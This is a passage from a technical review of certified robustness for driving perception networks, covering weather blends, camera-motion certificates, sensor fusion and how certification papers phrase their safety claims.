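Ghalan and colleagues argue against using a norm ball for these conditions. They say that a ball large enough to contain a night image also contains images no camera could produce, so a bound over it "says nothing about real-world disturbances".

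A proof over a set of images holds for every image in it, even if some of the others are impossible. If a network passed the test on a ball that contained both night images and impossible ones, the proof would still cover its steering at night.

No useful steering network could pass certification at a radius large enough to include the night image. Suppose the pixel values of a clear street scene have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, and the night image differs from the clear one by 60 grey levels root-mean-square. Replacing every pixel value with the average gives a flat grey image only 50 grey levels from the clear one, so a ball of radius 60 around the clear image contains it. If two such scenes have the same average brightness, but one shows a left bend and the other a right bend, both balls contain the same grey image. A network can't pass in both scenes, because it would have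 to steer almost as far left on the grey image as on the first bend and almost as far right as on the second.

A network that steers properly is therefore certain to fail, so its failure is no evidence of how it performs at night. In that sense, Ghalan and colleagues are right to use a narrower set.

### Earlier certificates for light and haze

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues had the idea of verifying a few physical quantities earlier, in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019). They expressed changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness as extra layers in front of a network. For brightness b and contrast c, these layers turn a pixel value x into (1 + c) · x + b and clip the result to the range from black to white. An existing verifier can then treat b and c as the inputs.

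Their results for traffic signs show how much a norm ball understates the lightness change that can be certified. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they first calculated how far each pixel value could move and verified a ball that allowed every value to move separately. This certified an average lightness change of 0.0025. Accounting for the link between the pixels raised the average to 0.134, and splitting the range into smaller pieces raised it to 0.332, more than 130 times the first figure. A search for failures found the first ones at 0.365 on average, so the last certificate was close to the true limit. The averages cover 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than ruling out every wrong class.

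Mohapatra and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the appeal of a straight blend. If a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. Averages of rotated images can belong to another class, so the verifier has to check rotations in many small pieces. Averages of images on a straight blend already lie on that blend, so averaging adds no new images. Fog with exponential attenuation follows a curved path and would probably need more pieces, but the theorem doesn't rule out verifying it.

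Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) model haze in *DeepCert* by blending every pixel with a single colour, as if everything were equally far away. They tested haze, contrast and blur on small networks for 32-by-32-pixel images of speed-limit signs, and ran formal proofs for haze.

For all 30 sign images examined, ordinary testing found the same haze limit as the proof. The exception was a CIFAR-10 photograph that first received a wrong label at a haze strength of 0.0723, although testing reported a limit of 0.365. The test halved its search range at each step. It found a wrong label at 0.5 and a correct one at 0.25, so it then searched only between those two strengths and missed the failure below them. The label was also wrong at 0.1 and 0.15, so testing every 0.05 would have caught this failure, but only a proof can rule out narrower failures between the tested strengths.

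A proof about haze doesn't cover haze combined with camera noise. At 80% haze, the toy network's row sums differ by only 4. Noise of 2 grey levels per value gives this difference a standard deviation of 4, so the network is wrong in 16% of frames. In the clear image, the row sums differ by 20, and the same noise causes an error in about three frames in ten million.

A passing result can also be meaningless when haze is extreme. At full haze, the image is a single solid colour. The two most accurate sign networks in Paterson and colleagues' study classify this blank image as one particular speed limit, so signs of that class appear almost immune to haze.

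Some researchers learn the perturbation set from data instead of writing a formula for it. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to compress driving images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Their training images included versions with changed brightness and motion blur. They then joined the reconstructing half to the steering network and verified the pair over ranges of those numbers. The proof covers every image that the reconstructing half can produce within those ranges, so it covers a real night image only if that image is among them.

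### Does robustness in a small ball carry over to weather?

A norm certificate could still be a useful predictor if networks with larger radii also tended to cope better with fog. Paterson and colleagues computed L-infinity and haze limits for two small sign networks and published the results for six images. The L-infinity limits range from 0.002 to 0.010 (0.5 to 2.6 grey levels), and the haze limits from 0.225 to 0.830.

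For two of the six images, the network with the smaller L-infinity limit tolerates more haze. For one of these images, a network with an L-infinity limit of 0.002 has a haze limit of 0.623, while the other network's limits are 0.006 and 0.525. On another image, the two networks have the same L-infinity limit, but one tolerates twice as much haze. Across the images, the average haze limit still rises with the L-infinity limit, from 0.43 at 0.002 to 0.67 at 0.006 and 0.74 at 0.010. These are a dozen selected results, so they can only suggest a tendency.

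Larger comparisons use attacks instead of certificates. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models and compares their performance under attack with their worst result across 15 kinds of image damage, including fog, snow, blur and noise. The relationship is "positive, but not strong", and appears only for attacks limited in the L2 norm. Attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels broke almost every model, which left no differences between models to correlate.

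Even the weak relationship may not mean that one kind of robustness causes the other. Models that were more accurate on clean images also tended to do better under L2 attacks and, to some extent, on damaged images, so differences in overall model quality would produce the same correlation.

Ford and colleagues found that training on attacked images improved robustness to small changes but significantly reduced accuracy in synthetic fog and at altered contrast. One possible reason is that such training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, since an attacker could have added them, and fog makes real patterns faint too.

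### Synthetic and real weather

All of these tests add weather to images by computer, and synthetic weather may not resemble the real thing. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They measured each model's accuracy on artificially damaged Cityscapes images and on real photographs of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated the correlation between the two accuracies across models, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

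| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic damage is a reliable proxy on average, and the first row supports this for ranking models. However, it is a poor proxy for fog and night. Based on the squared correlations, synthetic fog accounts for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog, and the brightness test accounts for 7% of the variation at night. The night result is not surprising, because the standard brightness test makes images lighter.

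This affects certificates as well as tests. Even a flawless proof over synthetic fog doesn't cover real fog, and fog is one of the two conditions where synthetic images are least predictive of real results.

### Tests with a full-size car

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, built a library of image changes with five strengths each. The top strength is the last one at which they could still understand the scene, so the scale is based on human judgement rather than a measurement such as metres of visibility. Every category of change exposed failures in their tests on a segmentation network and a simulated lane-keeping system.

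In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) then applied an extended version of the library to the live camera images of a Volkswagen Passat. A network steered the car at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. Artificial sun glare caused failures at the three highest strengths, while artificial darkening caused one only at the highest. The synthetic fog took almost 0.3 seconds per image to compute, which was too slow for a moving car, so they did not test it on the road.

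The network's steering errors on recorded images correlated only moderately with its failure rate on these drives (rank correlation 0.56). None of the five changes with the largest recorded errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. On the road, a small steering error changes the next camera image, and the errors can build up. The bounds of Ghalan and colleagues have the same limitation, because they cover images from fixed positions and not the views from a car that has already drifted.

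The same car also drove in real conditions: on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops and in sun glare. The original network completed one of 12 runs. In glare, all three of its runs ended in collisions, two of them before it had covered 15% of the route. It also failed to complete any of its three runs with real raindrops, although it had completed the road test with the strongest artificial raindrops. The test in real conditions used a longer route, which may account for some of the difference.

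Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the network on a mix of clean and artificially changed images, and it completed all 12 runs. The artificial changes were often crude, so training images apparently don't have to look like real weather to be useful. But twelve runs on one street are limited evidence. Even if the runs were independent, a network that failed 22% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing all of them.

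## Camera vibration and viewpoint change

When a camera shakes, the whole scene moves across the image, and the pixels along every edge switch between dark and light. Fog and darkness also change pixel values, but they leave everything in the same place.

### One pixel of movement

Suppose a black area meets a white one along a vertical edge 100 pixels long. If the edge moves sideways by one pixel, 100 pixels turn from black to white. Each has three colour values, so 300 values change by the full range, as with the black-to-white sticker at 20 m. The L2 norm of the change is therefore √300 = 17.3, about a hundred times the street-scene radius of 0.17. The L-infinity norm is 1, the largest possible.

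Smaller movements produce smaller changes, because a pixel averages the light that falls on it. If the edge moves by a fraction s of a pixel, the 300 values change by s each and the L2 norm is 17.3s. A radius of 0.17 therefore covers a movement of a hundredth of a pixel, and an L-infinity radius of 8/255 covers about a thirtieth. A street scene has many edges, so the L2 radius covers even less movement.

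A camera with a focal length of f pixels that rotates by an angle θ moves the centre of the picture by f · tan θ pixels. With the Cityscapes focal length of about 2,260 pixels, one pixel corresponds to 0.025 degrees, and one degree to 39 pixels. A hundredth of a pixel corresponds to 0.00025 degrees. Moving one end of a 10 cm bracket by less than half a micrometre tilts it by that much. With a wider lens, the same rotation moves the picture by fewer pixels. If 1,024 pixels span 90 degrees, the focal length is 512 pixels and one pixel corresponds to 0.11 degrees.

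When the camera moves sideways by t, an object at distance d shifts by f · t / d pixels in the image. Moving the camera 1 cm shifts a sign 20 m away by 1.1 pixels.

### Voting over camera positions

Certificates for camera motion set a limit on the camera's angle or position, much as the weather certificates set one on fog strength. A program then computes which images the camera could take within that limit.

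*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) certifies vision models against camera motion in a simulated room called MetaRoom. The network has to identify which of 20 household objects is on a table in the room. The room is represented by a dense cloud of coloured 3D points. To render the view from any camera position, the program projects the points onto the image and keeps the one nearest the camera at each pixel.

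Their method applies randomized smoothing to the camera instead of the pixels. It moves the camera by a random amount with standard deviation σ, renders the view, and repeats this many times so that the network can vote. If the winning label has a share of at least p₁ and every other label at most p₂, the certified range along one axis is

(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in metres or degrees. When p₂ = 1 − p₁, this is the formula of Cohen and colleagues with camera movement in place of pixel noise. The proof relies on movements adding up, as 2 cm and then 3 cm make 5 cm. Rotations about a single axis also add up, but the result of rotations about different axes depends on their order. The experiments cover one kind of movement at a time.

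Hu and colleagues tested 120 images of 160 by 90 pixels, taken 2.8 m from the table. They used 1,000 random movements per image and 99% confidence. The results table shows figures for the larger of their two networks, which they trained on images with camera movement.

| Movement | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards and backwards | ±10 cm | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 70.8% |
| Up and down | ±5 cm | 89.2% |
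| Roll (turning about the line of sight) | ±7° | 88.3% |
| Pitch (tilting up and down) | ±2.5° | 86.7% |
| Yaw (turning left and right) | ±2.5° | 96.7% |

The focal length is 386 pixels, so a yaw of 2.5 degrees shifts the image by 17 pixels, a tenth of its width. If one black-to-white edge runs the full height of the image, the shift changes the pixel values by an L2 norm of 68, or 83 grey levels root-mean-square. As with the night images, a norm ball of that size would usually contain a featureless grey image.

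The certificates are also fairly tight. For yaw, the smoothed network identified the object from all 100 tested positions in 98.3% of cases, only slightly above the certified 96.7%. For sideways movement, it did so in 80.0% of cases, compared with the certified 70.8%.

Such a network is difficult to run in a car because the certificate applies to the vote, which needs views from many camera positions. The car would have to render these views from a dense 3D model of the street, including the traffic, or physically shake its camera before each decision. Hu and colleagues also tried the vote on a real robot arm, with 10 random movements instead of 1,000 and without certification. Accuracy at the worst of 10 tested positions rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

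### A chain of small balls

In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the need to shake the camera by adding noise to the pixel values, as in ordinary smoothing. The network therefore needs only the image the camera took. The 3D model is needed only for the proof.

The program renders the scene from positions along the range, spaced so closely that each pixel in any image between two neighbouring positions has the same value as in one of the two rendered images. If D is the L2 distance between those two rendered images, the squared distances from the in-between image to each of them add up to D², so the nearer one is at most D/√2 away. If the certified L2 radius around every rendered image is larger than D/√2, the certified balls cover every image in the range.

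Small norm balls can certify a large movement if there are enough of them. For a range of ±10 mm towards and away from the object, the program needed 3,500 rendered images, about 6 micrometres apart.

Certified accuracy was much lower than in 2022. At ±10 mm it was 22%, or 39% when a diffusion model removed the noise first. With denoising, it fell to 30% at ±20 mm. Without denoising, it was 19% for ±5 mm of sideways movement and about 15% for a yaw of ±0.25 degrees. The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the abstract is relative to the 2022 method, which certified 49% in the same comparison.

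Both smoothing methods have a small chance of issuing a false certificate. Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, consider this unacceptable for safety-critical uses. They instead calculate linear bounds on every pixel value over a range of camera positions, and an ordinary verifier can then propagate these bounds through the network. They report that this takes less computation than smoothing when the range is small. The metaroom task in the VNN-COMP contest uses the same simulated room.

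### Flat signs and pure rotation

A 3D model is unnecessary if the scene is flat. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) verified networks against rotating, scaling, shearing and shifting a flat picture. As the picture rotates, each pixel value follows a curve, which they enclose between straight segments fitted to a sample of angles. The curve could still cross a segment between two samples, so they calculate how fast the pixel value can change with the angle and move the segments outwards far enough to rule this out. This maximum rate is a Lipschitz constant of the picture's movement, not of the network.

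For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, this method certified 48% of 50 images against a 10-degree rotation, compared with 20% when a single straight line bounded each side of the curve. Another test split a 30-degree rotation into ten pieces and certified 93% of the images.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method to movements of the camera. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a road marking. For a yaw of ψ, a pixel x columns from the centre of the new image takes its value from the old image at

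f · (f sin ψ + x cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ)

columns from the centre. At x = 0 this is f · tan ψ, as before. At the side of a Cityscapes image, a small yaw moves the picture about 20% further than at the centre.

The evaluation used 100 images from each of several datasets. None of the traffic sign images were certified for any of the six kinds of movement, over ranges of 0 to 5 degrees and 0 to 1 m. A classifier that checks whether a runway is visible did little better, with 16% of images certified for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

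These results don't prove that the networks fail under all these movements. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the traffic-sign cases, and the straight segments also enclose images that no camera could take. The runway result for 10 cm is surprising, because even with the Cityscapes lens, a movement that small would shift the image of a runway 1 km away by less than a quarter of a pixel. Either the classifier is extremely sensitive or the bounds are too loose. The angles for the standard datasets depend on the focal length, which Durand and colleagues had to assume. For handwritten digits, they certified 76% of images at a yaw of 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10 degrees.

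Durand and colleagues also point out that if a camera only rotates about its optical centre, the homography is exact for any scene, flat or not. A program can therefore calculate the rotated view from a single photograph, except for the strip that enters at the border.

This would allow a chain of small balls for street scenes too. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image have a root-mean-square difference of 10 grey levels. A one-pixel shift then has an L2 norm of 70. If the image changes evenly during the shift, balls of radius 0.17 cover it with centres at most 0.34 apart. That takes about 200 balls per pixel of movement, or 8,000 per degree with the Cityscapes lens. The Lipschitz-constrained network of Massena and colleagues certifies an image in about 0.1 seconds, so one degree would take 13 minutes. SegCertify, at about a minute per image, would need almost six days. The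 correct labels would have to move with the scene, because one degree shifts it by 39 pixels and a segmentation network that kept every pixel's label would be wrong.

### When the car ahead turns

The certificates so far are for cameras alone. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The version published in 2025 describes this as the first certificate for such systems. The camera stays still, and the car ahead either turns by up to 30 degrees in either direction or stands 10 to 15 m away. The tests use 62 scenarios from the CARLA simulator for each movement, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels.

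Huang and colleagues add noise to the pixel values and to the positions of the lidar points, and divide the movement into steps of 0.1 degrees or 1 cm. A detector outputs numbers, such as its confidence and the corners of a box, so they take the median over the noisy copies instead of a vote. If the image can differ from the nearest step by M₁ and the lidar points by M₂, with noise of σ₁ and σ₂, the combined distance is

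√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)

At a distance of 0.5, for example, the median confidence between steps cannot fall below the 31st percentile at the nearest step. In the table, "detected" means a certified confidence above 0.8, and "box" means a certified overlap with the true 3D box above 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, ±30° | Box, ±30° | Detected, 10–15 m | Box, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
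| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs is the only detector with certified boxes over the full ranges. Combining sensors is not enough to achieve this, since FocalsConv also combines them. The two percentages for CLOCs at ±30 degrees are for separate criteria, so the share of scenarios that meet both could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

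Smoothing also reduced detection at ±20 degrees, where the original CLOCs detected the car at every tested angle in all scenarios and the smoothed version did so in only half. At ±30 degrees, the original did so in 3% of scenarios and the smoothed version still did in 50%.

The proof assumes that the difference between the scene and a step is greatest at the end of the interval. The certificates depend on this assumption, which Huang and colleagues tested by experiment but did not prove.

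### Brackets, braking and vibration

None of these ranges comes from measurements of vibration or mounting errors on vehicles. Hu and colleagues list the lack of any driving test as a limitation of their 2024 method. By simple geometry, a camera tilts by 0.57 degrees if one end of its 10 cm bracket sits 1 mm too high. If the front of a car with a 3 m wheelbase dips by 5 cm under braking, a camera fixed to the body tilts by 0.95 degrees.

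Both tilts are within the ±2.5 degrees that the 2022 method certified for most household objects, but they exceed the ±0.25 degrees at which the 2024 method certified about one image in seven. They are also thousands of times larger than the 0.00025 degrees that a street-scene radius of 0.17 covers for a single edge. Even a vibration of 0.05 degrees would shift the Cityscapes picture by two pixels.

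A permanent mounting error can be dangerous even when the network recognises everything correctly. If the camera points 0.57 degrees too far to one side, the system misplaces a pedestrian 50 m ahead by half a metre. A certificate for the label "pedestrian" doesn't cover that error.

### What the geometry leaves out

Parallax makes near objects move further across the image than distant ones. If the camera moves 5 cm sideways, an object 5 m away shifts by 23 pixels in a Cityscapes image, and one 50 m away shifts by 2. A homography describes the image motion of only one flat surface, so it can be correct for a sign but wrong for the street behind it.

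Occlusion causes a related problem because a sideways movement can reveal someone behind a parked car, and a single photograph contains no information about what was hidden. MetaRoom's full 3D model handles both effects as long as nothing in the room moves. A variant of the 2024 method needs only the points visible from one position, but it must assume that no hidden point would appear in front of them.

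A camera with a **rolling shutter** reads the rows of the image one after another. Suppose this takes 20 milliseconds and the camera vibrates from side to side by 0.05 degrees, 50 times a second. A vertical pole then appears as a wave that swings two pixels each way. No single camera angle produces this image, so a certificate over a range of angles doesn't cover it. Separate bounds on each pixel value would cover it, provided every row's angle is within the range, but they are much looser.

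Motion blur occurs when the camera moves during the exposure. When a car turns at 20 degrees per second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears the image over 8 pixels. The smeared image is an average of the sharp views along the way. The bounds of Batten and colleagues and of Durand and colleagues each define a convex set of images, which contains the average of any images in it. If the verifier certifies the whole set in one pass, the proof also covers blur from movement within the certified range, although certifying blur was not a goal of either paper. This is exactly true only if pixel values are proportional to light, and most cameras apply a tone curve that makes them not proportional.

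## How certification papers word their safety claims

Papers on certified driving networks usually open by explaining why safety matters. Massena and colleagues write that guarantees are "crucial" when machine learning makes decisions in driving or healthcare. Ladner and colleagues, who ran the 2026 VNN-COMP contest, call such guarantees "essential for certification and reliability". These statements explain the motivation for the research and don't depend on its results, so they are not evidence that a network is safe.

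Readers can check a paper's claims of evidence against its results, but its motivation may describe an application that it doesn't test. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, describe sampling images from a system's operational design domain (the roads, weather, light and speeds it has to handle), certifying each one and comparing its radius with an acceptance criterion. Their experiments, however, use everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They find that using 10 to 100 times fewer noisy copies commonly shortens the radius by only about 20%, and they claim only this saving. The passage about driving is motivation, so it would be wrong to cite the paper as a test on driving images.

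### Six papers compared

The table covers six papers that certify networks on driving images, give safety as a reason for the work and report how large a change they tested. Three date from 2025 or 2026. The papers use different methods and kinds of image. They are not a random sample, so the table shows how the wording varies but not how common each wording is. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) certifies two networks that take dashcam frames as input. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extends a certificate to a car's steering and speed.

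| Paper | Safety motivation | Image size | Range tested | In grey levels | Test size | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghalan and colleagues, 2026 | A network that passes every test can still fail on the road | 84 × 28 on the highway | Blends from clear to fog, night or low sun | As large as the rendered weather | 133 positions on the arterial | "a viable complement to simulation" |
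| Massena and colleagues, 2025 | Driving and healthcare need reliable decisions | 1024 × 1024 | L2, 0.1 and 0.17 | 0.014 and 0.024 root-mean-square | Whole Cityscapes test set | Certified segmentation in real time |
| Manginas and colleagues, 2025 | Safe deployment in critical domains | 320 × 240 | L-infinity, 0.00001 to 0.001 | At most 0.003 to 0.26 | About 630 frames | "we verify a safety property" |
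| Anani and colleagues, 2024 | Safety-critical uses need certification | 2048 × 1024 | L2, 0.17 to 0.82 | 0.017 to 0.083 root-mean-square | 200 images | Coarser labels reduce abstentions |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Safety of automated vehicles | 87 × 64 | Car ahead turns by up to 30° or stands 10–15 m away | Not a limit on pixel values | 62 scenarios per movement | First certificate for detectors that combine camera and lidar |
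| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Wrong predictions can crash a car | Not stated | L2, 0.55 to 2.26 | Unknown without image size and pixel scale | Three datasets with 19,200 frames in all | The system "ensures the car drives safely" |

In these six papers, larger certified changes do not go with stronger conclusions. Ghalan and colleagues certify some of the largest changes but draw one of the more modest conclusions. Yang and colleagues state the strongest conclusion, but their paper alone does not give enough information to convert their radii into grey levels.

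### A safety property on dashcam frames

Manginas and colleagues trained two networks. One detects whether a frame shows a red light or a car in front, and the other outputs whether to brake or accelerate. The safety property requires the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and never to brake and accelerate at once. A formula turns the outputs of both networks into the probability that this property holds. A frame counts as robust if bound propagation proves that the probability stays above 0.5 for every change to the frame within the radius.

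The share of robust frames was 96.8% at a radius of 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and zero at 0.001. The paper gives no pixel scale. If black is 0 and white is 1, the largest radius is about a quarter of a grey level, and on the other common scales it is smaller still. Changing a single input value by one grey level would therefore exceed all four radii. The networks may be more robust than these figures suggest, because the simple form of bound propagation used here gives loose bounds. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training, which prepares a network for such proofs, to allow much larger radii.

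The rule requires the two networks' outputs to be consistent with each other, not with the road. If both miss a red light, the detector reports a clear road, the other network accelerates, and the rule still holds. A network that always braked would also satisfy it on every frame, at any radius. The two networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate on the test frames, so joint failures are probably rare, but the proof doesn't exclude them. A narrower description would be that the networks' outputs keep satisfying the rule under changes far smaller than one grey level.

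### From a camera frame to speed and steering

Yang and colleagues point out that a certificate for a label is of limited use until someone works out how the car uses the label. The effect of a wrong label can range from almost nothing to a crash.

In their system, a network classifies the weather or the road surface from a camera frame. A lookup table converts the label into a range for the cornering stiffness, the sideways force the tyres produce per unit of slip angle. The range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian for sunny weather and 20,000 to 40,000 for snow. The controller uses this range to set a maximum safe speed and the steering settings. If an attacker makes a snowy road look sunny, the controller overestimates the grip and drives too fast.

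The certificate uses randomized smoothing but tolerates errors on the cautious side. Each label has a "safe set". For light rain, it contains light rain, heavy rain and snow, so only "sunny" is unsafe. The L2 radius is (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), as in camera motion smoothing. Here p₁ is still the winning label's share of the vote, but p₂ is now the share of the unsafe label with the most votes.

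For example, suppose that with σ = 0.5 the vote is 70% light rain, 25% heavy rain and 5% sunny. An ordinary certificate has to guarantee that heavy rain doesn't win, which gives a radius of 0.30. The safe-set certificate only has to guarantee that sunny doesn't win, which gives a radius of 0.54.

Within the radius, the theorem guarantees that the controller is "robust", meaning that the car's deviation from its ideal path stays below some constant and that the car settles towards the behaviour of a reference controller. The guarantee assumes that the label for the unaltered image was right. The theorem gives no value in metres for the constant, so it does not by itself show that the car stays in its lane. By contrast, Ghalan and colleagues start from the 0.668 m that their car has to spare on each side.

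A label in the safe set also doesn't guarantee that the control proof applies, because the proof requires a range that contains the true stiffness. If an attack changes the label from light rain to snow, the new label is in the safe set, but the range for snow ends at 40,000 and the range for light rain starts at 60,000. The car would slow down, which is probably safe, but the proof would no longer apply. In the example, the proof applies only up to the ordinary radius of 0.30, within which the label cannot change.

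The published radii run from 0.55 to 2.26 and come from noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. One table lists a radius of 2.26 for a noise level of 0.25. That radius is nine times the noise level, but even with 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the largest radius that can be certified is only about 3.8 times the noise level. The table's radii therefore probably have their rows and columns swapped. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.55 would be a root-mean-square change of 0.36 grey levels in a 224 by 224 image and 0.08 in a 1024 by 1024 one.

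### When the disturbance exceeds the radius

The theorem guarantees nothing outside the radius. The classifier can return an unsafe label there, and the controller then sets its speed for the wrong road. The experiments give some idea of the consequences, but the attack size is given only as "δ = 255", without a unit. If this is an L2 norm on a scale from 0 to 255, it equals 1.0 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is larger than some of the certified radii and smaller than others. If it is the largest change to any pixel value, the attacker can replace the whole image.

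Without an attack, the car's measured instability was zero on all three datasets. The table shows its instability under attack. The paper gives no unit for instability, but higher values are worse.

| Dataset | Attack, no smoothing | Attack, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 200 | 6 to 25 |
| RTK, road surfaces | 37.5 | 19 to 29 |
| RobotCar, recorded drives | 61.5 | 7 to 23 |

Smoothing helped in every case, but some instability remained. The attack may have exceeded the certified radius on some frames, or the network may have been wrong before the attack. Either way, these numbers do not support the claim that the system "ensures the car drives safely and efficiently in malicious driving environments". Yang and colleagues also write that a different attack, meant to slow the car down, cut its average speed on CARLA from around 28 to 13, but their tables list 29.42 without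 the attack and 27.36 with it.

A second version of the system estimates the stiffness directly as a number. The smoothed estimate is the median over noisy copies, and the theorem gives a range around it. This range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile for attacks up to ε = σ, and from the 0.1st to the 99.9th for attacks up to ε = 3σ. Yang and colleagues call it surprising that the guarantee holds for "adversarial perturbations of arbitrary magnitude".

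The theorem's range of stiffness values comes from the clean image. The range extends at least β to either side of the clean estimate, which the theorem assumes is within β of the true stiffness, so the true value is inside the range whatever the attacker does. But a car under attack does not have the clean image. The argument can be repaired if the car computes the percentiles from the altered image and widens the range by β at each end, but only for attacks up to an ε that the designer has fixed in advance. A larger ε gives a wider range, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a wide range degrades driving and, in the extreme, makes the vehicle stop. A designer may therefore prepare for an attack of any chosen size, but no single setting withstands attacks of every size.

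This version had better measured results than the first. Its instability was zero on all three datasets at every noise level, compared with 200 for the unsmoothed network under attack.

### How a result becomes a larger claim

The same few changes of wording appear across this literature. They can occur without any intent to exaggerate, and readers can check for each one.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) introduces a traffic-sign task by saying that signs "play a crucial role in ensuring road safety", then lists radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 without a unit. These must be grey levels on a 0 to 255 scale, because on a 0 to 1 scale a change of 1 turns black into white. The largest radius that Manginas and colleagues tested is printed as 0.001. The number 15 is 15,000 times as large, but if 0.001 is on a 0 to 1 scale, the change in the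 image is only about 59 times as large. The contest radii are values that verifiers were asked to check, not proven results.

A paper can make its scale clear without comparing its radii to a physical disturbance. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) say verification matters partly because real inputs contain sensor noise. Their radii on photographs of the surface of Mars run from 0.0003 to 0.0009. On a 0 to 1 scale, even the largest is less than a quarter of a grey level, so the certificates would not cover the rounding in an 8-bit image.

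Manginas and colleagues leave out the limit on perturbation size when they define robustness in their introduction as the property that "input perturbations do not affect the reasoning output". The formal definition two pages later limits the perturbations to ε, but someone who reads only the introduction could think the property covers fog or a sticker. Yan and Yin include the limit by writing "any perturbation within such radius", and they add that the guarantee holds only with high probability.

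Some papers present tests on small images as representative of real-world use. Manginas and colleagues describe their experiment as having "high-dimensional input and larger networks, which are typical of real-world applications". Their frames have 76,800 pixels, while a Cityscapes frame has 27 times as many. Le and Cao chose the Mars photographs to show their results in a "mission-critical setting", but first shrank them to 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale.

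Ghalan and colleagues crop and shrink a 640 by 480 camera image before it reaches the network, and the car drives with the same small input. Both operations are linear, so blending two small images gives the same result as blending the full-size images and then cropping and shrinking the blend. Their proof therefore also holds for full-size blends. A certificate for a small network input has implications for the camera frame if the shrinking is part of the system, but not for a different network that reads the frame at full size.

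Some safety claims leave out abstentions. Yan and Yin write that any perturbation within the radius "will give a robust prediction". That is true of the ideal vote, but in practice an attacker inside the radius can still force an abstention. Yang and colleagues' table of safe sets has no entry for an abstention, so it is unclear what range the controller would receive. Massena and colleagues count every abstention as an error because abstentions "still impede the decision making process". This makes SegCertify's figures look worse than counting only wrong labels would, but it is more useful for a planner that needs a label for every pixel.

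Yang and colleagues put all four weather labels in the safe set for "sunny". This makes the certificate true by construction for any frame that the network labels sunny, because no attack can produce an unsafe label, whatever the network has learned. The same holds for "asphalt". The logic is sound if the road really is sunny or dry, since every other label makes the car more cautious. But if the network mislabels a snowy road as sunny, the same rule counts that label as safe.

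In a footnote to their vacuous certificates, those for clear weather, Ghalan and colleagues write that such a certificate is "true but is not informative". They are less careful in their conclusion, where they state that the method "correctly predicted every highway outcome", a count that includes two of the vacuous certificates.

Certification papers use one trained network to represent a method. Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and the order of the training images. All were about 99.4% accurate. At a radius of 0.007, a verifier certified 54% of the test images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. For Mars photographs, it was up to 11.8 points. Le and Cao found no confidence intervals in eleven papers that reported improvements of 2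 to 10 points in certified robustness, and they mention work on autonomous driving among the research that omits them.

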